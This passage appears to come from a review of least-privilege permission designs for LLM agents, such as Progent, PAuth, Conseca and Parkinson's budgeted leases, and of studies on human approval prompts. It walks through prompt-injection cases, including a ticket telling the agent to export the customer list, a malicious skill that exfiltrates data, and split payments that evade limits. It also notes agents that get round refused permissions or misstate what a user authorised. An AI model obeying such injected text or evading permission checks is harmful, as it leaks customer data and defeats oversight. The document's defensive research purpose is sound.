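Noyan's comparison with a Lambda invocation depends on using a new agent for each task. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar design that also limits the data the agent receives. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and history. For each task, it starts a temporary agent, which receives only the information the task requires, deals with outside services and then ends. A prompt injection that takes over the temporary agent should end with it, unless the software that checks its answer passes the injection back to the persistent agent.

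An agent's task is like a serverless function in how long its credentials last, but less so in how the company chooses its permissions. A developer can write a Lambda function's role, test it before release and use it for thousands of invocations. For an agent, the company has to predict the permissions anew for each task, and they are first tested when the agent runs it.

### What does a task need?

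These measures assume that every task has one correct set of permissions. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) try to calculate that set. Their system finds the OAuth permissions, or scopes, that cover each tool call in the agent's plan. A scope that covers more tools counts as more sensitive. An optimisation program then picks the least sensitive combination that covers the whole plan, and the user approves any scope the agent doesn't already have.

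Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. When commercial language models chose the permissions themselves, they picked the best combination in only 70–83% of cases, and open models did so in 20–34%. MiniScope added a few percent to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted the user for confirmation in 18–60% of cases, depending on the type of user.

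A task may have more than one optimal set of permissions, however. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope uses its cost model to choose between such sets, and that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the optimum is unique. Suppose the support agent can find a delivery date either in the order record or through a courier's tracking tool. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other. If the label lists the order record but a system grants the tracking tool, the test records both an over-grant and an under-grant, even though the agent could finish the job.

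In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. They call an action, such as reading sensitive files or sending data out, over-privileged for a given request if the request doesn't authorise it or the task still succeeds without it. One skill they found was supposed to record work sessions and draw a chart, but it also contained instructions to send the report to a stranger's Telegram account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history.

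This definition makes it possible to test whether an action is necessary by removing it and running the task again. But removing actions one at a time can give misleading results. If a skill checks the delivery date in both places, the task may still succeed when only one check is removed, so both could appear unnecessary even though the task needs one of them.

SkillScope analyses a skill's instructions and code, generates requests that a user might make, and tests suspicious actions against them. It then rewrites the skill so that over-privileged actions run only for tasks that need them. It found such actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or 9.6%. In its evaluation, rewriting the skills cut occurrences of these actions by 88.56%, and the legitimate tasks still finished.

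### Progent writes rules for the arguments

Noyan's classifier chooses from a fixed list of permissions. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write rules that also cover arguments. For the request about ticket 4812, it might write:

```
allow read_ticket  when ticket == 4812
allow read_order
allow issue_refund when amount <= 50
```

At this stage the model has received only the request and the tool definitions. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that don't match a rule, so the agent can't use `send_email`. The software returns an explanation when it blocks a call, and the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

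The request doesn't contain the order number, so the rule for `read_order` has to start out broad. After a tool call that might reveal something useful, the model can propose new rules based on the result. Here it could restrict `read_order` to order 5530. Because an attacker may have written the result, Progent compares the old rules `P` with the new rules `P′` before applying them. With `A(P)` as the set of calls that `P` allows, the change takes effect automatically only if:

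`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

An SMT solver checks whether a change to the rules expands permissions. This program can prove whether any call would satisfy the new rules but not the old ones. If such a call exists, the change needs approval, either from a person or from a rule written in advance.

The solver guarantees that permissions don't grow without approval, but it can't guarantee that the model narrows them correctly. If ticket 4812 contained another customer's order number, 7731, the model might restrict `read_order` to that order. The new set of calls would be smaller, so the solver would accept it, and the agent would be able to read only the wrong customer's record. The shop could prevent this by taking the order number from its own database before the agent opens the ticket.

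Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the same benchmark Costa and colleagues used for FIDES:

| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Rules from the request only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates allowed, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

Almost all of the improvement came from rules written before the agent had read anything. Progent also completed about as many legitimate tasks as the undefended agent, whereas FIDES left many unfinished. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person reviewing the expansions would have few to read.

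On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions looked relevant to the user's task. Shi and colleagues also wrote injections that targeted the updates, for example by telling the model to allow all tools. These raised the success rate only slightly, even with every expansion approved.

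The AgentDojo test is easier than the shop's problem in one respect. Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the results mostly measure how well Progent limits the agent's actions, not what it reads. They also left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop an attacker who stays within what the task allows. A customer who lies about a late delivery also stays within what the task allows.

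*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may relax its limits when a tool's result contains hostile text. The solver can detect such a change, but whoever reviews it must still reject it.

### PAuth asks the service what it expects

Progent puts the check beside the agent, while Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, move it to the services that receive the calls. They argue that narrower permissions can't solve the problem, because the right value for a call may not exist when the task starts. If a user asks to pay a quarter of their credit card balance, no permission written beforehand can contain the amount.

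In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task. Each service uses its own language model to translate the text into a short program, then keeps only the parts that determine the call it expects to receive. Suppose the staff member asks for a $30 refund if the delivery on ticket 4812 was late. The refund service might derive:

```
let ticket = read_ticket(4812)
let order  = read_order(ticket.order_id)
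assert order.delivered > order.promised
issue_refund(order.id, 30)
```

The service never runs this program. It uses it to check the agent's call in these steps:

1. The agent calls `read_ticket` and then `read_order`. Each service signs its result together with a record of the call that produced it.
2. The agent calls `issue_refund` and attaches the signed results.
3. The refund service verifies the signatures, so it knows that the agent didn't invent the dates or the order number.
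4. It repeats the date comparison and works out which order and amount it should have received.
5. If they match the call, it pays. Otherwise it asks the user.

A misled agent can't change the order to 7731 or the amount to $50 without triggering a question. But the check depends on `ticket.order_id` coming from the shop's records. If the customer typed the number into a form, the signature would prove only that the ticket service returned it.

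Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that changed an argument, used a tool the task didn't need or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. It never interrupted the user when a task's wording specified everything. With the original wording, it interrupted the user with a question in 29 of the 100 tasks, because a detail was missing or was in a file the agent hadn't read yet.

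The researchers wrote the bad calls themselves instead of trying to trick an agent into making them. That seems a fair test of the enforcement, since PAuth compares exact values regardless of what persuaded the agent. The test is weaker evidence that the models would translate harder requests correctly. Two of the researchers checked the translations by hand and found no errors, but most of the tasks were unambiguous.

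For the 29 incomplete tasks, Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent find the missing details, rewrite the request and highlight what it has added. One request asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and to look for the details in a message. The rewritten version gives her name, email address and channels. The user then approves it, so a wrong address will be caught only if the user notices it.

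PAuth also lets every service involved read the whole task, which a company may not want if some of those services belong to outsiders. It doesn't prevent an agent from repeating an approved call in another session, so `issue_refund` still needs to record which orders it has refunded.

### Where does the scope come from?

If an attacker can influence the scope, a system may enforce it perfectly and still permit the attack. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, designed Conseca to address this problem. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and from context that the developer has chosen to trust. The model never receives the contents of emails or files. Software then checks every command against the policy. The policy includes a reason for each rule so that people can review it.

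The prototype's trusted context included email addresses and the names of files and folders. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send mail only from Alice's account, only to company addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject, and did not let it delete anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 office tasks. It completed an average of 14.0 with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that allowed no changes. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about urgent security flaws to another employee. Without a policy, the agent did this even when its task was to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

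A prototype with 20 tasks and one planted email can't show how often Conseca would stop attacks in general, but the exception shows a limit of policies based only on the user's request. The user had let whoever wrote the emails choose the actions, so such a policy can either block the job or allow actions that a stranger may have chosen.

Developers also have to be careful about which data they trust. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address can be long enough to contain instructions. At a support desk, strangers choose the subject lines and attachment names, so the shop shouldn't trust either.

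*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, sets an upper limit on authority for the whole task before it receives any repository text or tool output. If the main agent hands part of the work to another agent, it can pass on only authority within that limit.

Some systems, such as MiniScope, calculate the smallest permissions needed for the agent's plan rather than for the user's request. If a prompt injection has added an email to the plan, MiniScope will find the least permission needed to send it, and the user has to notice that they never asked for an email. Once the user has granted a scope, MiniScope doesn't stop an injection from causing more calls within that scope.

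*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides at every step which tools an agent can use. The system sorts tools into low-risk ones, which only read, and high-risk ones, which change something. If the agent proposes only high-risk calls, AgenTRIM makes exactly those tools available. That filter would let a malicious call to `issue_refund` through, since the agent proposed it. The protection comes from a second language model, which judges each high-risk call from a summary of the task so far. Another model writes the summary from the request, the calls made and their results, so text from a ticket could end up in it. Betser and colleagues nevertheless report fewer successful attacks on AgentDojo than with any of the benchmark's own defences. Progent and CaMeL also keep successful attacks low, but Betser and colleagues report that AgenTRIM completes more tasks.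 They took the Progent and CaMeL results from the original papers instead of rerunning those systems.

The table compares the systems by what they read, when they decide and what enforces the decision.

| System | What it reads | When it decides | What enforces the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's system | The task description and department | Before the task | The credentials the agent receives |
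| Conseca | The request and trusted context | Before the task | A check of every command |
| PAuth | The signed request and tool definitions | Before the task | Each service, using signed results |
| Progent | The request, then tool results | Before the task and after some calls | A check of every call, with approval for expansions |
| MiniScope | The agent's planned calls | When the agent submits a plan | A permission check and the user's approval |
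| AgenTRIM | The proposed calls and a summary that draws on tool results | At every step | A tool filter and a language model |
| SkillScope | A skill's instructions and code | Before people install or use the skill | Changes to the skill itself |

Conseca, PAuth and Noyan's system compute permissions without using tool results. Progent's results suggest that this doesn't have to weaken protection much, because its first rules alone stopped most attacks. It does cause problems for tasks that depend on details in the excluded data, such as the 29 that PAuth sent back to the user.

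Companies can also separate calculating permissions from enforcing them, and test each one. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers list the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model can't add to them. The service checks every request against that list. One version also ties the credentials to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. That version passed all eight tests, including those with replayed and stolen tokens. Because the researchers write the list themselves, the paper avoids the hardest part of the problem, getting the list from ordinary language.

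Zhu and colleagues trust the user's instructions but not everything in the prompt, because a request can include text pasted in from elsewhere. The shop could put pasted text in a separate field that isn't passed to the classifier. But if a staff member pastes in a customer's message and types only "deal with this", the classifier would have too little information to work out any permissions, and the staff member would have to specify what they want done.

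## What should happen when the task changes during a session?

Permissions that fit one request may not fit the next. Suppose the support agent has summarised ticket 4812 and refunded order 5530. The staff member then asks it to email the customer about the refund and then check this week's 35 other late orders. The text of ticket 4812 also contains an instruction to export the customer list. The shop has a tool for this, `export_customers`, which its marketing staff use to send the whole list to a chosen address.

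In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs and adjusting them as the task evolves. Wider access should require explicit authorisation, and whoever deploys the agent should decide at which points in the work to require it. The recommendation does not specify when to remove a permission or what to do about text the agent has already read.

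A designer could choose among four policies:

- Accumulate: the host software adds any permission that a call lacks and keeps it until the session ends.
- Start afresh: every request begins a new task with new credentials and a clean context.
- Remove: once the agent has read untrusted text, it keeps only tools that read.
- Approve: a person has to approve each addition outside the model, and the approval covers only the calls that person saw.

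The timeline shows which permissions would be active after each event. T is permission to read ticket 4812, O to read order 5530, R to refund that order, E to email its customer, L to read the 35 late orders, and X to export the customer list.

| Time | Event | Accumulate | Start afresh | Remove | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Staff member asks for a summary and a refund if late | T O R | T O R | T O R | T O R |
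| 10:01 | Agent reads the ticket | T O R | T O R | T O | T O R |
| 10:02 | Agent tries to pay the refund | T O R | T O R | T O (refused) | T O R |
| 10:05 | Staff member asks for the email | T O R E | O E | T O | T O R E |
| 10:10 | Staff member asks about the late orders | T O R E L | L | T O L | T O R L |
| 10:12 | Agent follows the ticket and tries to export the list | T O R E L X | L (no attempt) | T O L (refused) | T O R L, plus X if someone approves |

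### What each policy costs

Accumulating permissions is the most convenient policy for the user because the whole context stays in place and nothing has to be carried over. However, it also lets the attacker get the customer list.

Refusing the export wouldn't be enough to make this policy safe. From 10:10 the agent can read 35 other customers' orders and still email the customer who wrote ticket 4812. If that customer also wrote the injection, the agent could send them the other customers' addresses in what looks like an ordinary reply.

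Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a current standard, recommends that an agent's software accumulate permissions. When a server refuses a call for lack of permission, it lists the scopes the call needs. The agent's software should then request a new token that covers these and every scope it has already requested, so that it doesn't lose permissions other operations need. The user may have to authorise the new token. The procedure has no step for giving scopes back, though AWS lists granting permissions after errors and never revoking them as a practice for companies to avoid.

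Starting afresh removes the attacker's text along with the rest of the context, so the injection can affect only the first task, when the agent has no permission to export anything. The new agent also has no memory of the earlier conversation. To carry out "Email the customer", it needs the host software to supply the order number (5530), the amount refunded and the fact that the payment succeeded. The software should take these from the shop's records, because a summary written by the old agent could contain the injection.

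Giving an agent new credentials without clearing its context protects less than starting a fresh session. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, proves this for small models of agents, using software that checks every step of the proof. Each agent follows a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted, but may also obey injected instructions. Dongol compares it with a reference agent that has the same plan and never obeys them. A defence passes if an attacker can cause only the leaks and actions that they could also cause through the reference agent. Starting a fresh session for each round of work passes, but restoring the agent's tools while the injection is still in its context fails for both leaks and actions.

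A clean context also helps only until the agent reads the ticket again. If the staff member asks for a reply that answers each of the customer's complaints, the agent has to reread the ticket, which puts the injection back in its context when it has permission to send email.

After the software removes permissions, an attacker can still influence what the agent tells the staff member, but the agent has no tool left that pays, sends or exports. Dongol proves that this works whatever the model does, provided that the software removes every tool an injection could call and that no later request from the user restores them. The software must remove the tools before the agent reads the attacker's email, because agents that lost them only afterwards failed.

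The context can stay in place, but the user loses a great deal of useful work. In the timeline, the agent can't pay the requested refund because it read the ticket a minute earlier. Dongol found the same problem in a banking task from AgentDojo, where removing the payment tool stopped the attacker's transfer but also blocked a legitimate bill payment. A list of approved payees blocked far less, though it wouldn't stop an injection from paying a listed company twice. The shop could still make the refund by having the agent check the delivery dates and pay before it opens the ticket. This wouldn't work for a reply that depends on what the ticket says.

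Removal also affects everything that comes later in the session. *AgentKernel* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, argues that marking a session's whole memory as untrusted is sound but unusable, because one excerpt from a web page makes most of the memory inaccessible. AgentKernel labels each item separately instead. This saves more of the user's work, but carefully written text could get the wrong label.

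With approval, the attacker gains whatever they can get a person to accept. The user loses time, and the injection stays in the context, where it can prompt the agent to ask again. In Dongol's models, approving a tool for its next use fails, because an injection can make the agent use the tool before it does the intended work. Approving one exact call passes, assuming the model eventually stops following injections. The staff member should therefore approve a particular email to a particular address, not the use of `send_email`.

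The shop can use different policies for different tasks. Checking the other late orders has nothing to do with ticket 4812, so the agent would lose almost nothing by starting fresh. The email about the refund needs only a few facts from the shop's records. Approving the exact text makes most sense for replies that depend on what a stranger wrote.

Within a task, the software can also withhold a permission until the agent needs it. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving an agent that follows a fixed plan only the tool for its current step. In the timeline, R would then be active at 10:02 but not at 10:00.

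### Who asked for the wider scope?

The request "Export the customer list" could come from a marketing manager or from a line in a ticket. An attacker can add a plausible reason, claim that it's urgent or say that a manager has agreed. Software that evaluates a request by its wording therefore relies on something the attacker controls.

The host software can identify how each piece of text arrived. The staff member's message came through a signed-in session, while the ticket came back from `read_ticket`, however persuasive its wording. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a security monitor that relies on this difference. It lets new authority take effect only through channels reserved for the agent's operators, so text that an attacker can influence can't expand what the agent is allowed to do. The monitor's check of a session's scope can make a decision stricter but never looser.

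The software has to keep its own record of where a request came from rather than rely on the agent's account. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent claimed that a user had asked it to save something to memory. The write succeeded under every approval design tested because the policy allowed it without requiring anyone's approval.

At the support desk, the staff member's typed request can authorise the email without an extra prompt. The export doesn't match anything the staff member typed, so it should need separate approval from someone allowed to export the list. Knowing that a request came from the staff member isn't always enough, since they may paste in a customer's message or tell the agent to do whatever the ticket asks.

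Refusals also need to last. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the limit. ClawSentry records refused effects and checks later calls against them for the rest of the session, because an agent can rename a command or switch tools and still do the same thing.

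### How carefully do people review approval requests?

Approval outside the model works only if the person pays attention, and recent studies suggest that people often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses a model to review each call blocked 89% of the same commands.

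The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic was also announcing that the automated check would replace most prompts, which gave it an interest in the result. But its users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary work, and the fall during a session is what one would expect from fatigue. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

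According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported accidents involving agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

People without a software background also approve many actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these.

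Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 97 of 245 excessive actions (39.6%), even though it saw about 11 prompts per person instead of 18. Reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful with the rest.

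The prompt's content seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An injection makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, so a prompt that describes only the next step doesn't show the problem.

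Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, and divided them among four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
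| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing more evidence accounts for most of the improvement. The gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, because with only 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The volunteers also made 12 decisions, far too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured. A support desk that used the best of these prompts hundreds of times a day would probably do worse than 24.2%.

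For the shop, the export request should show who the recipient is, how many customers are on the list, and that no staff member asked for it. The second email to ticket 4812's author is a harder case because a prompt that shows only an approved customer's address would leave out the 35 other orders in the agent's context. The prompt should also show which records the email's text draws on.

A company can also ask users to approve a plan instead of every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes both approaches, along with prompts in the programming tools Codex and Gemini CLI for approving one specific expansion of access. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect disagreement about the work rather than safety, but they show that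 people read plans.

Approval can't protect against effects that nobody is asked to approve. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split one payment into smaller ones always succeeded when only individual payments had a limit, and never succeeded when the total was also limited.

### Why old credentials keep working

If credentials last 15 to 60 minutes, as AWS recommends, an eight-hour AgentCore session needs between 8 and 32 sets of them, and each renewal is a chance to drop permissions that the current task doesn't need. AWS role credentials last an hour by default, but administrators can raise this to 12 hours, which is longer than the session.

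Waiting for credentials to expire is too slow to enforce a change of task. Under the removal policy, the refund permission must end at 10:01, but even the shortest-lived credentials issued at 10:00 work until 10:15, so the host software or a gateway has to reject the refund call.

Issuing narrower credentials doesn't help if the agent still has the old ones. Suppose the host software obtains credentials `C₁` at 10:00, valid for an hour, that allow T, O and R. At 10:10 it obtains `C₂`, which allow only L. A session policy limits only the credentials it came with, so nothing about `C₂` changes `C₁`. Until 11:00, code that holds both can use:

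`P(C₁) ∪ P(C₂) = {T, O, R, L}`

The current task needs only L, but the agent's environment could still issue a refund. If `C₁` never left the host software, the software can delete its copy. If malicious code might have copied `C₁`, someone has to revoke it before it expires.

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke temporary credentials after AWS has issued them. But AWS checks their permissions every time they are used, so an administrator can remove those permissions by changing a policy. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches a policy to the role, denying every action to sessions that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. The extra time allows the policy to spread through AWS's systems.

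The button affects everyone who uses the role, so if 20 staff members have agents running under one role, using it to stop the agent that read ticket 4812 also interrupts the other 19. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how to deny a single session by name instead. The shop could give each task its own session name, such as `ticket-4812-refund`, and deny that name if something went wrong. The software can also attach a source identity when it requests credentials. Nobody can change this label afterwards, and it stays with the session even if the session takes on another role.

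AWS warns that policy changes may take a few minutes to take effect. If `issue_refund` accepted any order number, an attacker making one call a second could issue 180 refunds of $50 in three minutes, for a total of $9,000. The shop should therefore reserve revocation for suspected theft. For ordinary changes of task, it would do better to hold the credentials outside the agent's environment and check each call as it arrives.

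### Showing the agent what its permissions cost

All four policies restrict the agent from outside. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that the agent should also see how much access its permissions give it, so that it can choose a way to do the job that needs less or give back access it no longer needs. The planner is the component that makes these choices, usually the language model.

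The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most permissions the agent can obtain without a policy change. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which rules out certain combinations of permissions for every agent. The main prohibited combination, which resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that sends data out or changes something. A session that has had access to sensitive data still counts as having it until the system discards the agent's context, even if the permission has lapsed, because the data may still be in the context.

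Permissions above the baseline cost a certain amount per minute:

`cost = s × Σ (h × w)`

- `w` is the power of each permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- `h` starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, including refused ones, then falls again over time.
- `s` is 1.5 if the session has one of the three dangerous properties and 3 if it has two. The agent can't buy the third at any price.

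Σ sums over all the permissions the agent has above its baseline. A separate program, the issuer, deducts the result from a budget that refills gradually. Every permission is also a lease, which the issuer withdraws when its time limit passes, when the planner gives it back, or when the budget reaches zero. Before choosing a tool, the planner can see how much more of the budget each option would use and how much its unused permissions are using. If the issuer refuses a request, it gives the reason and any alternative that would use less of the budget.

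Parkinson and colleagues report no experiments. Their numbers come from a short simulation whose settings they chose to illustrate the design. The budget has 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

In one simulated task, a programming agent must fix a failing build in a public code repository. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute, while reading and writing costs 12. The planner reads for six minutes to find the fault, then requests write access. Because this is a repeated request, the total rises to 14 units a minute. It finishes six minutes later and releases both permissions, having spent (6 × 1.5) + (6 × 14) = 93 units. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units and left write access open more than three times as long.

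In another task, the agent follows an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It requests one private repository a minute, and its budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It gets eight repositories but doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth. The issuer combines that request with the next 21 and shows the owner a single question about 22 private repositories, during a task that was only supposed to summarise public reports. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to the eight repositories, which it has had for 11 to 18 minutes each. The ceiling, not the budget, keeps the code from being published, blocking both attempts, including one made after access has ended.

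### Could a misled planner exploit the budget?

Parkinson and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the planner completely. The ceiling, the budget and the leases still apply, because the issuer enforces them whether or not the planner takes the costs into account. This works only if every route to a resource goes through the issuer. The token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file would have bypassed the whole system. The labels for untrusted input and sensitive data must also be correct, and the issuer must be able to withdraw credentials early. If the planner gives up write access after six minutes, for example, a token that stays valid for an hour would still allow writes.

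An attacker can still do some damage within the limits. They can make the agent waste its budget so it can't do legitimate work. They can use the prices to learn which resources are sensitive, or make a request for more access look routine to the owner. The budget limits how much the agent can reach and for how long, but not how much harm it does with that access. Eight private repositories are a lot to expose, and Parkinson and colleagues accept that disclosure can take seconds. They recommend putting anything irreversible under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

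Nobody yet knows whether an honest planner would respond to the costs. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that see no costs, agents told to prefer minimal permissions, agents that see costs, and agents that see costs and have an enforced budget. In the closest existing test, by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, cost labels on tools often delayed agents' use of a powerful tool without preventing it. But those agents lost nothing by ignoring the labels, so a budget that can run out might have more effect.

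The ceiling would also be a problem for the support desk. Ticket 4812 is untrusted input, order 5530 contains sensitive data, and a refund changes something, so the issuer would refuse the refund however much budget remained. It would refuse the email for the same reason. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can block legitimate work, and suggest that the owner approve each exception or that a trusted program pass cleaned data to a separate session. The shop would still need approvals and clean contexts for the agent's most ordinary job.
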